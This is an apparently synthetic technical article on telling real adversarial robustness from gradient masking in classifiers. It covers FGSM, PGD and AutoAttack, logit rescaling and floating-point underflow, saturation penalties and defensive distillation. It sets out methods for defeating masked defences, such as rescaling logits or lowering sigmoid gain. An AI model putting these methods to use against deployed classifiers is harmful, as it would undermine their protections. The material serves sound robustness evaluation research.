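# Telling genuine adversarial robustness from gradient rescaling in normalizing and sparsifying neural network layers

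## Adversarial examples, decision boundaries and the gradients that attacks follow

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed in a small, deliberately chosen way to make a machine-learning classifier mislabel it. In images, the change can be too small to see. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made GoogLeNet, a large image classifier of the time, mislabel a photograph by changing each pixel by no more than the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. Adversarial robustness is resistance to such changes.

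Some proposed defences change the network's layers. Certain layers saturate, so their output levels off for large inputs. Others normalize their inputs or set weak ones to zero, often in imitation of the brain. Networks with such layers have scored well in robustness tests, but most of those tests search for adversarial examples by following a gradient, and these layers change the gradient. A good score may mean that the nearest adversarial example is further from the original input, or only that the search failed to find a close one.

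### From pixels to a decision

A neural network classifier maps an input $x$, such as the pixel values of an image, to one score per class. The network predicts the class with the highest of these scores, which are called logits and written $z_1, \dots, z_K$. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, $L = -\log p_y$, where $y$ is the true class. The loss is close to zero when the network assigns nearly all the probability to $y$, and it grows as that probability falls.

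The margin is the true class's logit minus the highest other logit, so it is positive when the prediction is right. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes, and the margin there is zero. Boundary distance is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes a correct prediction.

The size of a perturbation is measured with a norm. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the three in common use. L0 counts the altered pixels, L2 is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, and L∞ is the largest change to any one pixel. An attacker's perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change allowed in the chosen norm. For small colour photographs, a common choice is 8/255 in L∞, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness).

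Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model, a very simple classifier, to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard set of 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits. The model computes a score $f(x) = w^\top x + b$, and the sign of the score determines the predicted digit. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean digits. The attack shifted every pixel by 0.25, up or down according to the sign of that pixel's weight, and the error rate rose to 99%. People can still easily read the altered digits.

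Small changes to many pixels add up to a large change in the score. If the average weight has magnitude 0.05 (an invented figure for illustration), one pixel's shift moves the score by only 0.0125, but shifting all 784 pixels so that their effects add moves it by 9.8. In general, the score moves by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, $\varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_1$. The L∞ distance to the boundary is therefore $|f(x)| / \lVert w \rVert_1$, so a digit with a score of 4 is about 0.10 from the boundary, well within the budget. The L2 distance is $|f(x)| / \lVert w \rVert_2$, the length of the perpendicular from the input to the separating plane. *DeepFool* (2015), a paper on finding minimal perturbations, starts from this distance. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) gives the corresponding condition for curved boundaries, which is that the smallest L2 perturbation ends exactly on the boundary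 and meets it at a right angle.

Random noise of the same size as an adversarial perturbation does far less harm because its small effects on the output mostly cancel. An attacker needs to know which direction to change the input, and usually uses the input gradient to find it.

### How FGSM and PGD use the gradient

During training, backpropagation computes how the loss changes with each weight. It can also compute how the loss changes with each pixel, which gives the input gradient, $\nabla_x L$. A positive entry means that slightly brightening that pixel raises the loss.

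The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, treats the loss as a straight line near $x$ and takes the largest step that the budget permits:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y)).$$

Under an L∞ budget, each pixel can change by up to ε independently of the others, so the perturbation that most increases a linear loss changes every pixel by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. This perturbation is optimal for the logistic model above, but for a deep network it is only an approximation, which is poor wherever the loss surface curves.

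Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single leap with many short steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the step as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\big).$$

The attack starts at a random point within the budget, computes the gradient there, moves every pixel by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss, and then applies the projection Π. In L∞, the projection clips any pixel that is more than ε from its original value back to that limit. The attack then computes the gradient at the new point and repeats.

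Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that a network that withstands PGD would withstand any attack that relies on gradients alone. Their evidence supports this well for the ordinary networks they examined, but withstanding PGD is less reassuring when a network's gradients are zero or meaningless, because all gradient-based attacks would then fail for the same reason.

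How one layer can have that effect follows from the formula for the gradient, which Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write out as

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \nabla_x z_i.$$

By the chain rule, each $\nabla_x z_i$ is a product of the derivatives of all the layers between the pixels and that logit. A single layer whose derivative is nearly zero, undefined or erratic spoils the whole product.

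Minimum-distortion attacks, such as Carlini and Wagner's, look for the smallest perturbation that succeeds, whereas PGD looks for the highest loss within a fixed budget. AutoAttack, a package by Croce and Hein, runs two versions of PGD that set their own step size, a minimum-distortion attack called FAB, and Square Attack, which uses only the model's output scores, not its gradients. Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. It found lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported for all but two of them, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13.

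### A distant boundary or a failed search

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after an attack within the budget. The true robust accuracy is the share that the model classifies correctly and whose boundary distance exceeds ε, which no attack measures directly. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) formally defines robustness in two ways, as the average worst-case loss within the budget and as the average distance to the nearest adversarial example, and notes that both are usually intractable to compute exactly. Attacks can only give an upper bound on robustness, while mathematical proofs can give a lower bound, though usually for small perturbations or for networks designed to make such proofs easier.

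A model is more robust if the distances from its inputs to the decision boundary have grown. With gradient masking, the boundary has not moved, but the attack fails to reach it because the model's input gradients do not help to find the adversarial examples that exist.

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) reports several attacks on networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Four of the networks show how much a network's behaviour can vary between attacks. Two of the four were adversarially trained, meaning that they learned from adversarial examples generated during training.

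| Accuracy (%) at a budget of 8/255 | No attack | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.5 | 43.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training with FGSM, at 16/255 | 71.0 | 77.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training with PGD, at 8/255 | 66.0 | 35.0 | 29.5 | 27.5 |
| Adversarial Interpolation, a published defence | 91.5 | 76.0 | 73.5 | 39.0 |

The network trained against FGSM was more accurate on FGSM-attacked images than on clean ones, so that accuracy is not a sensible measure of robustness. PGD reduced its accuracy to zero. Gomes plotted the loss along the gradient and found that in masked networks it rises sharply very close to the image and then falls, so a single long step passes the peak and reaches a point that does not fool the network. The PGD-trained network is much less accurate under FGSM, but its accuracy hardly changes as the attacks get stronger, as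 one would expect if the decision boundary really is farther from the images.

Adversarial Interpolation kept 73.5% accuracy against PGD, and an attack that uses no gradients was no more effective, but AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 39%. That is still higher than the PGD-trained network's 27.5%. A model can evidently mask its gradients and also have some real robustness, and Gomes argues for treating masking as a matter of degree.

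A successful attack proves that a model is not robust at that input, but a failed attack does not prove that it is robust, because a better attack might succeed. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, applies the same standard. It counts a model as safe only when the permitted region contains no adversarial examples, including any that following the gradient would not find.

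### Three kinds of obfuscated gradient

Some networks learn to mask their gradients during training, as the FGSM-trained one did, while others are designed in a way that makes masking unavoidable. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) call the result of such designs obfuscated gradients and distinguish three types in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*.

*Shattered gradients* are missing or wrong, either because an operation has no useful derivative or because the computation is numerically unstable. Thermometer encoding, for example, is a defence that replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 on a ten-level scale becomes 1111110000. A tiny change in the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, which makes the derivative zero. Rounding has the same effect. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) describes this effect in quantized networks, which store numbers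 at low precision to run on small devices, and warns that their apparent resistance to attack gives a false sense of security.

*Stochastic gradients* come from randomness at test time. Stochastic activation pruning, for instance, drops a random selection of units on every run, so each run gives the gradient of a different network.

*Vanishing or exploding gradients* tend to arise when a defence feeds a network's output back in as input many times. PixelDefend did this to clean up each image before classifying it. The unrolled loop is in effect an extremely deep network, and its gradient is a product of so many derivatives that it shrinks towards zero or grows very large.

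Athalye and colleagues then examined nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Each was said to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the network, but none came with a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the team broke six of these completely and one partially with attacks adapted to each defence. Their techniques included substituting a smooth function for a layer with no usable gradient and averaging the gradient over many random draws. Every attack stayed within the perturbation limit set in the original paper.

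The new attack cut the accuracy of thermometer encoding alone on CIFAR-10 to 0%, from about 50% under its designers' own attack. When thermometer encoding was combined with adversarial training, accuracy fell from 80% to 30%, which is worse than adversarial training without the encoding. PixelDefend fell from a claimed 46% to 9%. The attack on Defense-GAN, a clean-up method similar to PixelDefend, only partly succeeded, leaving 55% accuracy on MNIST. The two defences that did not obfuscate their gradients were both forms of adversarial training, and the team could not push their accuracy below what the designers had reported.

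Researchers then began testing their defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the defence. But in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen newer defences, nearly all of which had come with such tests, using techniques already in the literature. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of evaluation methods, still lists gradient masking as an unsettled problem, with no single procedure that covers every setting.

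### Why look to the brain

The perturbations that fool deep networks do not fool people, so Nayebi and Ganguli (2017), in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, looked to biology for a defense. If networks are vulnerable because they add up many small inputs, as in the digit example, biological neurons may escape the problem because they cannot add that way. Electrically active channels in a neuron's dendrites, the branches that receive its input, limit the number of connections that sum linearly to tens or hundreds. Much of the dendritic tree is far below or far above its firing threshold. Nayebi and Ganguli therefore trained networks whose units were mostly saturated, and these did very well against gradient attacks.

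Within weeks, Brendel and Bethge (2017) replied in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"* that more than 98% of the gradient's entries were exactly zero in their own saturated network. The human evidence is also weaker than it looks, because attackers made those images by following a network's gradient, and nobody has had a brain's gradient to follow. Carlini and colleagues note that people also appear vulnerable to some adversarial examples when they see an image only briefly.

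Other layers have similar origins. Divisive normalization divides each unit's response by a constant plus the pooled activity of a group. *Inhibitory normalization of error signals improves learning in neural circuits* (2026) cites learned versions of it as explanations of how cortical circuits keep their activity in range. A k-winners-take-all layer keeps its k largest activations and sets the rest to zero, a crude model of neurons inhibiting their neighbours. Sparse coding, which represents an input by a few active elements of a learned dictionary, has long served as a model of the visual cortex. Some evidence supports the hope that biologically inspired layers improve robustness. A 2024 survey, *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models*, reports that a simulated primary visual cortex at the front of an image network outperformed several conventional defences.

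Each of these layers also changes the gradient that an attack depends on, and can do so without eliminating it. In gradient rescaling, a layer multiplies the gradient by a factor, often a tiny one, but leaves the decision boundary unchanged.

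## How a gradient can shrink while the decision boundary stays in place

The simplest way to rescale a gradient is to multiply all of a trained classifier's logits by the same positive number β, which requires no special layer. The highest logit is still the highest, so the predictions and the decision boundary don't change, but the gradient that an attack follows can fall to zero.

### Multiplying the logits by a constant

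Gupta and Ajanthan (2022), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, write the input gradient of the cross-entropy loss after scaling as

$$\nabla_x L = \psi(\beta)\,\beta\,J, \qquad \psi(\beta) = p(\beta) - e_y.$$

The Jacobian $J$ contains the derivative of every original logit with respect to every pixel. The error signal $\psi$ is the softmax output for the scaled logits minus the one-hot label $e_y$, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Scaling leaves $J$ unchanged but changes the gradient through the factor β and through $\psi$, which shrinks as β grows if the input is correctly classified.

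With two classes the competition between these effects is easy to see. If $m$ is the margin before scaling, the gradient becomes

$$\nabla_x L = -\frac{\beta}{1 + e^{\beta m}}\,\nabla_x m.$$

For a correctly classified input $m$ is positive, so the exponential outgrows β and the gradient tends to zero as β increases. It also tends to zero as β approaches zero. The error signal is then near its largest, because the network gives both classes a probability of about one half, but the factor β in front wipes it out. The gradient is largest in between, where the scaled margin is about 1.28. For an input with a margin of 10, the figures are:

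| β | Scaled margin | Wrong-class probability | Multiplier on the margin's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.0005 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.027 |
| 1 | 10 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 20 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 11 | 110 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴⁷ |

With more than two classes, the gradient is β times a sum over the wrong classes, $\sum_{i \neq y} p_i(\beta)\,\nabla_x(z_i - z_y)$, so changing β changes the relative weights of those classes as well as the gradient's length. A large β puts nearly all the weight on the wrong class with the highest logit. A very small β weights every wrong class almost equally, including those the attack cannot reach within its perturbation budget. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) derive the scaling factor that makes the useful part of the gradient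 largest, and their attack recomputes it at every step. Using a fixed factor instead can weaken the attack. When Gupta and Ajanthan divided the logits of an adversarially trained network by ten, its accuracy under PGD rose from 48.73% to 61.27%, probably because the attack was pushing towards too many classes at once.

### When the probability rounds to zero

The gradient never reaches zero in theory, but a computer rounds it to zero because 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the usual format for these calculations, cannot represent positive numbers much smaller than 10⁻⁴⁵.

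Suppose the true class's logit exceeds its closest rival's by 10. The rival's probability is about 4.5 × 10⁻⁵, which the computer can store easily, and the gradient computed from it points the right way. Multiplying the logits by 11 widens the gap to 110. The probability should then be 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁸, but it underflows and the computer stores exactly zero. The whole error signal is now zero, so the gradient is zero too, and the attack has no direction to follow. Dividing the logits by 11 before the softmax restores the gap of 10 and the gradient with it. An attacker can rescale the logits in a private copy of the network and use the resulting images against the original, since both make the same decisions.

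Yu and Xu (2023), in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*, report that the probability rounds to zero at a gap of 16.64 in 16-bit arithmetic, 103.28 in 32-bit and 744.44 in 64-bit. Of the three defended CIFAR-10 models they measured, two had gaps below about 10. In the third, trained by a method called neural level sets, most gaps were between 5,000 and 25,000, so higher precision would not have helped.

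That third model classified 81.30% of images correctly without an attack. Yu and colleagues found that 100 steps of PGD with the ordinary cross-entropy loss lowered this only to 79.12%. With rescaled logits, the same number of steps lowered it to 40.12%, close to AutoAttack's 39.77%. Croce and Hein had already found that almost every entry of this model's gradient was zero until they divided its logits.

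In 32-bit arithmetic, however, the gradient disappears in stages. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) shows that the true class's entry in the error signal rounds to zero at a logit gap of about 16.6, because standard software computes that entry by adding a tiny number to 1, and rounding discards the tiny number. The software computes the wrong classes' entries without this addition, so they stay nonzero up to a gap of about 88, or somewhat further on systems that keep extremely small numbers at reduced precision. For logits of 9, −9 and −9, a gap of 18, the standard functions already return a loss of exactly zero.

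Barron and colleagues wrote about training, but the same arithmetic affects attacks. Between these two thresholds, the gradient still contains the part that raises the wrong classes' logits but no longer contains the part that lowers the true class's logit. If some change to the image raises all the logits together, an attack may use up its perturbation budget on that change without narrowing the gap between the true class's logit and the others. The zero loss also causes a problem for AutoAttack's cross-entropy version of PGD, which checks whether the loss has risen to decide when to shorten its steps.

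### Small, missing and misdirected gradients

A rescaled gradient affects an attack differently depending on whether the gradient is only small, has been lost to rounding, or points in the wrong direction.

A small gradient that points in the right direction is a problem only for attacks that use its length. For example, the version of L2 PGD that Gupta and Ajanthan describe multiplies the raw gradient by a fixed step size and adds the result to the image. With two classes, the error signal at a margin of 10 is about 11,000 times smaller than at the decision boundary, so a step size that suits the end of the search will barely move the image at the start.

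Attacks that minimize a fixed weighted sum of the loss and a distance penalty have the same difficulty. Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ around the original image for a cross-entropy objective, against 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example. A weight on the loss large enough to start the search is therefore hundreds of thousands of times too large by the end, and the search becomes greedy. On MNIST, the cross-entropy objective still succeeded every time, but for randomly chosen target classes its perturbations were about a quarter larger than those from a difference of logits.

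FGSM and L∞ PGD use only the sign of each gradient entry, so they take the same step whether the gradient is large or tiny. L2 attacks that first divide the gradient by its length also take the same step regardless of its size. With two classes, scaling has no effect on these attacks unless rounding changes the gradient's signs or direction. With more classes, scaling can also affect them by changing the relative weights of the competing classes in the gradient.

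Rounding can cause problems before the gradient's entries themselves underflow. Computing the gradient's length means squaring every entry, and in 32-bit arithmetic the square rounds to zero once an entry falls below 2⁻⁶³. Barron and colleagues report that this happened in their networks at a margin of about 38. Adam, the optimizer used in Carlini and Wagner's attack, divides each entry by a running measure of its size plus a small constant, by default 10⁻⁸. Adam therefore compensates for scale only while the entries are well above that constant, which Barron and colleagues' analysis puts at margins below about 18.

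Rescaling logits can also weaken attacks that use a model's output probabilities instead of its gradients. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, changed only the scale of the logits in a language model trained to classify film reviews. Its accuracy on unaltered reviews stayed at 88.96%. Under TextFooler, an attack that replaces words, accuracy rose from 17.82% to 54.35% when they made the model extremely confident. It returned to 17.82% when the attacker first rescaled the logits to give sensible probabilities. Making the model extremely unconfident raised accuracy under the attack only to 20.98%.

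Some defences rely on this effect. In *Random Logit Scaling*, Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026) multiply the logits by a random factor to confuse attackers who can see the scores. They state that this defence does not work against attackers who use only the predicted label, which the scaling never changes.

A gradient of exactly zero also defeats sign-based attacks, because the sign of zero is zero and the pixel does not change. More steps do not help, and a random starting point helps only if it lands where the gap is smaller. If rounding noise has replaced the gradient, a sign-based attack takes full-sized steps in arbitrary directions, which is little better than adding random noise to the image.

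If softmax saturation is shrinking the gradient, the attacker can rescale the logits or use a loss without a softmax. The gradient of Carlini and Wagner's logit difference, $\max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y$, grows in proportion to β and does not saturate. Attacking the neural level sets model with this loss reduced its accuracy to 40.07%, about as far as rescaling did. Croce and Hein point out that an extreme scale factor could still mask this loss, so they divide the difference by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, which cancels any such factor. In Yu and colleagues' test, the normalized loss reduced accuracy only to 45.10%, so a loss that is unaffected by scaling is not necessarily the strongest choice.

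None of these remedies can recover information that the Jacobian has lost, because multiplying a zero derivative by any β leaves it zero. Rescaling can also fail when the softmax seems to be at fault. Carlini and Wagner divided a distilled network's logits and could not explain why FGSM still failed on it.

When rescaling makes FGSM or L∞ PGD more successful, the cause may be zero gradient entries becoming nonzero or other entries changing sign. Gupta and Ajanthan argue that only the first is possible, because these attacks use only the gradient's signs. That follows with two classes, but with ten, rescaling also changes how much each rival class contributes to the gradient, which can flip signs. Counting the zeros directly, as Croce and Hein did, settles whether they explain the improvement.

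A gradient that points the wrong way weakens every attack that follows it, including those that ignore its length. Partial rounding of the error signal is one cause, and a layer that divides by a quantity computed from the input can be another. AAA, a defence that Dashtbani and colleagues describe, misdirects attackers deliberately. It adjusts the output scores so that the loss an attacker computes slopes the opposite way, or rises and falls like a sine wave. Rescaling the gradient by a constant would not help in either case, but an attacker can beat the reversed slope by stepping backwards. For the sine wave, Dashtbani and colleagues built an attack that switches direction whenever it has made no progress for a set number of steps, and they report that it raised success rates by more than 35%.

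### Dividing the margin by its gradient

The size of a gradient alone is not evidence of robustness. In the example with a gap of 10, multiplying the logits by 11 made the margin's gradient 11 times larger and the loss's gradient zero, but did not move the decision boundary. The margin alone is not evidence either, since it also grew 11 times. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) treats the logit margin as proportional to distance in the network's internal feature space, assuming the classes are equally spaced there, but this does not give a distance in pixels.

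Dividing one by the other removes the arbitrary factor. Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, estimate the distance from an input to the boundary between its class and class $i$ as

$$d_i \approx \frac{z_y - z_i}{\lVert \nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_i \rVert_q}.$$

This is the distance formula from the digit example, with the gap between two logits in place of the score and the gradient of that gap in place of the weights. The denominator is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries for an L∞ budget and the gradient's Euclidean length for an L2 budget. The estimated boundary distance is the smallest $d_i$ over all wrong classes, which may not come from the class with the second-highest logit.

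Multiplying the logits by β multiplies both the margin and the gradient norm by β, so the estimated distance to the boundary does not change. A margin of 2 with a gradient norm of 40 gives 0.05, as does a margin of 200 with a norm of 4,000. A margin of 2 with a norm of 4 gives 0.5, and here the smaller gradient indicates a more distant boundary. The estimate must use the gradient of the logits with respect to the pixels. The loss gradient is unsuitable because it contains the error signal and does not scale in proportion to the margin. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) applies the same formula to hidden layers, but has to normalize the results because rescaling inside a network can change those distances without changing its predictions.

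The estimate is exact for a linear classifier, but for a deep network it is a first-order approximation, good only if the gradient stays roughly constant all the way to the boundary. In ordinary networks the gradient is often close to constant. Carlini and Wagner found that the target class's logit changed almost linearly along the straight line from an image to its adversarial example, with a correlation above 0.9. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports a long-standing hypothesis that the boundary near an image resembles a linear classifier's, though with evidence that it tends to curve in one direction.

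The distance formula can be wrong even when the boundary is flat. Suppose the digit classifier passes its score through tanh, which levels off at 1 and −1. The sign of the score is unchanged, so the boundary stays in place, and a digit with an original score of 4 is still about 0.10 from it in L∞. But the slope of tanh at 4 is about 0.0013, so the formula now gives a distance of about 19, on a scale where pixels run only from 0 to 1. Saturation shrinks the gradient much more than the score, so it doesn't cancel out of the ratio as multiplication by a constant does.

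The formula also fails when the gradient is zero, noisy or wrong, because it relies on the gradient to estimate where the boundary lies. Elsayed and colleagues, who used the ratio to train networks, added a small constant to the denominator to prevent numerical problems and capped the loss to keep training stable when the denominator was small, but neither change makes the estimate accurate.

When the gradient is reliable but changes between the image and the boundary, the usual remedy is to move the image by a fraction of the estimated distance, recompute the ratio there and repeat. DeepFool works this way, and *Input margins can predict generalization too* (2023) uses a variant that checks every rival class at each step. If the search ends at an image that the network misclassifies, the length of the perturbation is an upper bound on the distance to the boundary. The ratio at the starting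 point is neither an upper nor a lower bound. A guaranteed lower bound requires a limit on how fast the logits can change throughout the surrounding region.

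## Saturating units and overconfident outputs

Nayebi and Ganguli's saturated networks, whose units mostly operate on the flat parts of their response curves, seemed to resist gradient attacks. Brendel and Bethge trained similar networks and found that most of the gradient had rounded to zero. The gradient can also round to zero at the softmax in any network with large enough logits, even one not designed as a defence.

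### A penalty on unsaturated units

Nayebi and Ganguli started from the Jacobian. If every derivative of the output with respect to a pixel is small, they reasoned, a small change to the image cannot do much. Penalizing the Jacobian directly takes too much computation in a large network, so they borrowed a cheaper penalty that Goroshin and LeCun had devised for autoencoders, which are networks that learn to reconstruct their input. It measures how far a unit's input $z$ is from the nearest flat part of its response curve $\phi$:

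$$\phi_c(z) = \inf_{z' :\, \phi'(z') = 0} |z - z'|.$$

They summed this quantity over every unit in every layer, including the readout layer just before the softmax, multiplied the sum by a weight λ, and added the result to the training loss. They had to raise λ gradually from zero for training to work.

A ReLU unit outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive inputs through unchanged. It is flat below zero, so the penalty is $\max(0, z)$. A sigmoid, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, is never exactly flat, so its penalty is the slope itself, $\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$. The unit also multiplies the gradient by this slope as the gradient passes back to the pixels. At an input of 10, the slope is about 4.5 × 10⁻⁵, and two consecutive layers like this multiply the gradient by about 2 × 10⁻⁹.

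Nayebi and Ganguli drew loosely on biology, without modeling dendrites. They wanted networks in which a small disturbance at the input would die out before reaching the output, as they expected it to in a neuron whose dendritic branches are mostly saturated. They also wanted to avoid adversarial training, because they doubted that a brain searches for its own adversarial examples and learns from them.

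They tested three kinds of network on MNIST, with an FGSM budget of 0.25 per pixel:

| Accuracy (%), clean / under FGSM | Sigmoid network | ReLU network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.6 / 0 | 98.1 / 0.41 | 99.35 / 5.62 |
| Adversarial training with FGSM | 92.27 / 81.71 | 92.29 / 91.04 | 99.32 / 83.83 |
| Saturation penalty | 97.01 / 94.43 | 95.24 / 94.59 | 99.33 / 98.45 |

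The saturated networks were trained without adversarial examples, yet they did better under FGSM than networks trained on them. Longer attacks that pushed the image towards a chosen wrong class also often failed. Gradient descent usually fooled the ordinary network in fewer than ten steps. In several cases, such as turning a 3 into a 7, it never fooled the saturated network, even in a run of 30 million steps. L-BFGS, a method that also estimates the curvature of the loss, failed in most cases within 1,000 iterations.

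To explain these results, Nayebi and Ganguli measured how fast the output probabilities change as the image changes. With $J$ as the Jacobian of the logits, a small step $dx$ in pixel space moves the output distribution by

$$dl = \sqrt{dx^\top J^\top G\, J\, dx}, \qquad G_{ij} = p_i\delta_{ij} - p_i p_j,$$

where $G$ is the Fisher information, a standard measure of distance between nearby probability distributions, and $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 when $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. They moved in a straight line from an image of one digit to an image of another. In the ordinary network $dl$ varied smoothly along the way. In the saturated network it stayed near zero and then spiked where the predicted class changed. At the spike, the saturated network was sensitive to a single direction in pixel space, while the ordinary network was sensitive to several.

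They inferred that a gradient attack would struggle to cross such a flat region. That is probably true, but it doesn't show how far away the boundary is, since the output can be flat around an image and still change sharply a short distance away. Measuring along a line between two real digits doesn't locate the nearest sharp change either. The measure also depends on the scale of the logits. With two classes it reduces to $dl = \beta\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,|dm|$, where $p$ is the wrong class's probability and $dm$ the change in the unscaled margin. At a margin of 10, multiplying the logits by 11 cuts the output's movement per unit of margin from about 0.007 to about 10⁻²³ without moving the boundary.

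Another part of their explanation does concern boundary distance. The saturated networks had heavy-tailed weights, with many values near zero and a few very large ones, as synaptic strengths in the brain also have. For a linear classifier that compares an input with two orthogonal prototypes $w_1$ and $w_2$, the smallest L∞ perturbation that moves an input equal to $w_1$ into the other class is

$$\varepsilon_{\min} = \frac{\lVert w_1 \rVert_2^2}{\lVert w_2 - w_1 \rVert_1}.$$

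Heavy-tailed weights keep the denominator small relative to the numerator. In simulations with 20,000 random weights, this distance, measured relative to the typical size of an input entry, was almost 40% larger for heavy-tailed weights than for normally distributed ones. It was up to 300% larger for weights sampled from a layer of the saturated network than for weights from the same layer of the ordinary network. The calculation uses no gradients, so gradient masking cannot distort it. But it applies to a linear classifier with random weights, and a deep network may not benefit in the same way.

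### Repeating the attack at a lower gain

Brendel and Bethge trained three-layer networks with the same penalty and saw the same apparent robustness. Their saturated sigmoid network had 96.6% accuracy under FGSM, compared with 97.2% on clean digits. But for 97.9% of the images, every entry of the gradient was exactly zero, so FGSM returned the image unchanged. The few nonzero entries were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than an ordinary network's, small enough to be rounding errors. FGSM still succeeded on 62% of the images with nonzero gradient entries.

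Lowering the gain, the factor that multiplies each sigmoid's input, made the gradient usable. Suppose a unit has an input of 40. Its output is within 10⁻¹⁷ of 1, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to exactly 1, so the slope $\sigma(1-\sigma)$ comes out as exactly 0. At a tenth of the gain, the input is 4 and the output is 0.98, so the unit is still on, but the slope is now about 0.018 and the unit passes a gradient back.

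Brendel and Bethge computed the gradient at lower gain, used it to make adversarial images, and tested the original full-gain network on them. Its accuracy fell from 96.6% to 1.7%. In the saturated ReLU network, they found that the softmax was saturated, so they scaled down the readout layer instead, and accuracy fell from 98.0% to 8.4%. They also varied the gain of the sigmoid network used to make the images. The attack was highly successful at gains below a thousandth, but at higher gains zeros appeared in the gradient, and the success rate fell as the number of zeros grew.

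The unmodified network misclassifies the images, so they are genuine adversarial examples regardless of why the first attack missed them. The networks also had the heavy-tailed weights that Nayebi and Ganguli described, but these weights evidently did not protect the networks.

Brendel and Bethge did not have the original code and could not rule out differences in implementation or settings, so they concluded only that nobody had yet shown the original robustness to be more than a numerical effect. They repeated only FGSM, so their work does not directly explain why the 30 million steps failed. If the two sets of networks were alike, though, one step along a good gradient did more than millions of steps along a bad one. Nayebi and Ganguli appear not to have published a reply. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, cites Nayebi and Ganguli's work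 as support for the view that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, then notes Brendel and Bethge's objection, without testing either.

### Defensive distillation

The ReLU result, where the trouble was in the softmax, closely parallels that of defensive distillation, a defence that Papernot and colleagues had proposed a little earlier. Defensive distillation uses a softmax with a temperature $T$, which divides every logit by $T$ before converting the logits to probabilities. The defender trains one network at a high temperature, records its output probabilities for the training images, and trains a second network of the same shape to reproduce them at the same temperature. The defender then uses the second network with the temperature set back to 1.

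Resetting the temperature to 1 after training causes the masking. During training the softmax receives $z/T$, so to give it a gap of 10 at a temperature of 100, the network has to learn a gap of 1,000 between logits. When the temperature returns to 1, the softmax receives the full 1,000, far beyond the point where 32-bit probabilities round to zero. Carlini and Wagner found that the sum of the logits' absolute values averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in one distilled at a temperature of 100.

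Papernot and colleagues reported that, on MNIST, raising the distillation temperature from 1 to 100 cut the success rate of the JSMA attack from 91% to 0.5%. JSMA changes a few pixels at a time, choosing those that most affect the output. Their version used the output probabilities, which had saturated. A version that uses logits avoids the rounding but also fails, for a reason unrelated to vanishing gradients. It gives equal weight to a change of 10 in any logit, even if the class is so unlikely that the change makes no difference, and distillation magnifies these irrelevant changes too.

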